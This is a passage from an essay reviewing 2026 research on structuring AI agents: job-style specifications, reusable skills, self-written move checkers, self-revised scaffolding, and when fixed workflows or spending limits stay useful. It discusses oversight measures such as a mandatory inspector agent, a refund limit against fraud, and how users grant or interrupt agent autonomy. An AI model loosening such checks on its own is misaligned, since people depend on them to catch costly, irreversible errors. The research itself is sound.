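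Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, proposes a broader specification, much like the job description a manager might give a new employee. It sets out the agent's mission, workplace, authority and reference material, and how to tell whether the job is done. Park's example is a travel assistant asked to prepare for a business trip to Busan. The assistant may make provisional bookings within company limits, but it can't book business class without authorisation. It treats a booking as confirmed only when the e-ticket arrives by email, not when the booking command succeeds, and then asks the traveller to approve the itinerary.

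Park argues that nobody can finish such a specification in advance, because requests leave out details that the agent has to fill in from context. That seems right, and it applies to the refund agent too. But Park only worked through two imagined cases and measured nothing, so the claim that this structure makes agents reliable is untested.

### Copying structure, and letting agents write it

A factory that wants a fixture at ten workstations has to buy ten fixtures. A software check that costs £1,000 to write costs almost nothing to copy, so if 10,000 agents use it, it costs 10p each. This is probably the biggest practical difference between structuring software and structuring a building. (A faulty check is just as cheap to copy.)

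Adapting a structured environment to a new job takes work in software too. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes a system at the Chinese technology company Tencent that uses agents to help run recommendation software. The agents make decisions at set points but don't run the whole process. Each new line of business takes about three to six person-months of engineering, plus 40 to 80 hours of human review a month.

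Agents may be able to do some of this work themselves. Much of the research concerns skills, folders of instructions, often with small programs, that an agent can load when needed. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, counted about two million public skills. They tested 18 combinations of model and scaffolding on 87 tasks. Skills written by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. They also asked three of the agents to write their own skills before starting.

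| Agent | No skills | Skills it wrote itself | Skills written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. Sometimes the agent never found the skill it had written. In other cases, writing the skill used up effort that the task needed, or the skill contained errors stated as fact.

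Testing and revising the skills makes a large difference. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an agent study failed attempts, rewrite the skill, try it again and submit each version to a separate reviewer. On 83 of the *SkillsBench* tasks, the revised skills scored 60.7% and skills written by people scored 56.4%. That gap is fewer than four tasks, so it is safer to conclude that the agent's skills were about as good as the human-written ones.

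Copying has a limit here too, because a skill that is easy to copy still helps little if the agent can't find it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that the benefit of skills dropped substantially as the tests became more realistic, with agents having to pick out useful skills from a collection of 34,000.

Those experiments measured average success, while *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla et al., 2026) tried to eliminate one kind of failure. In a chess competition, 78% of the losses by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and now old model, came from illegal moves. The researchers had the same model write a program to check its moves. Whenever the program let an illegal move through or crashed, the model received the error and revised the code, on average about 14 times per game.

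The finished programs allowed no illegal moves in 145 text games, each tested with about 10,000 moves. With its checker, the small model won 56% of its two-player matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38%. For 16 one-player games, the small model also wrote programs that chose every move without a language model. These programs scored slightly higher on average than GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, which is much more expensive.

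Games are unusually well suited to this kind of restriction because they have fixed rules, reset themselves and report illegal moves immediately. The researchers left out nine games whose moves are free conversation, which are the games most like handling a refund.

*Self-Harness* (2026) comes closer to ordinary work. Agents looked for patterns in their own failures, proposed small changes to their scaffolding and kept only those that passed regression tests, which check that nothing else has broken. Success rates rose for all three models on all three benchmarks, including on tasks the agents hadn't used when making the changes. These benchmarks also score the work automatically, so the results show that agents can build useful structure for themselves where good tests already exist. There's much less evidence that they can do it where tests are missing.

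### When a fixed workflow becomes a hindrance

Like SWE-agent's special commands, a workflow can become unnecessary as models improve. If developers fixed the order of the steps because an older model planned badly, the workflow may prevent a model that plans well from skipping a useless step or taking a better route.

Some evidence supports this worry. Pan and colleagues found that a new model can break a workflow built around an older one, so some teams keep the old model running alongside the new. *Self-Harness* also concludes that good scaffolding depends on the model. Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more independence than people give them. Claude Code's longest stretches of work grew steadily rather than jumping with each new model, which suggests that users were partly catching up with what existing models could do. Among Anthropic's own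 staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic sells these agents, and the figures come mostly from programming.

Some developers treat their restrictions as provisional. *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026) describes two agents that devise equations for how materials respond to force. One agent proposes equations and the other inspects them. The proposing agent can't skip the inspection, because Claude Opus 4.7 produced physically invalid equations in about one in ten unchecked proposals. The developers say the mandatory inspection suits current models and isn't a universal rule.

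Other kinds of structure should stay useful for longer as models improve. Skills add knowledge without removing any options, and strong models still benefit from them. With the same scaffolding, GPT-5.5 gained about 16 percentage points from human-written skills, while the weakest model tested gained four. The refund agent's £50 limit should also stay useful, because a convincing fraudster might fool even a better model.

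People may change how they supervise agents before they stop supervising them. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Interrupting works less well when an action is hard to undo, such as a refund that has already reached someone's bank.

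The shop could test whether it still needs a restriction by running each new model on past cases with and without it. This test would work well for a clumsy workflow, whose drawbacks appear in almost every case, but badly for a limit that prevents one expensive mistake in 10,000 refunds. In a trial of 300 cases, that limit would almost certainly look useless.
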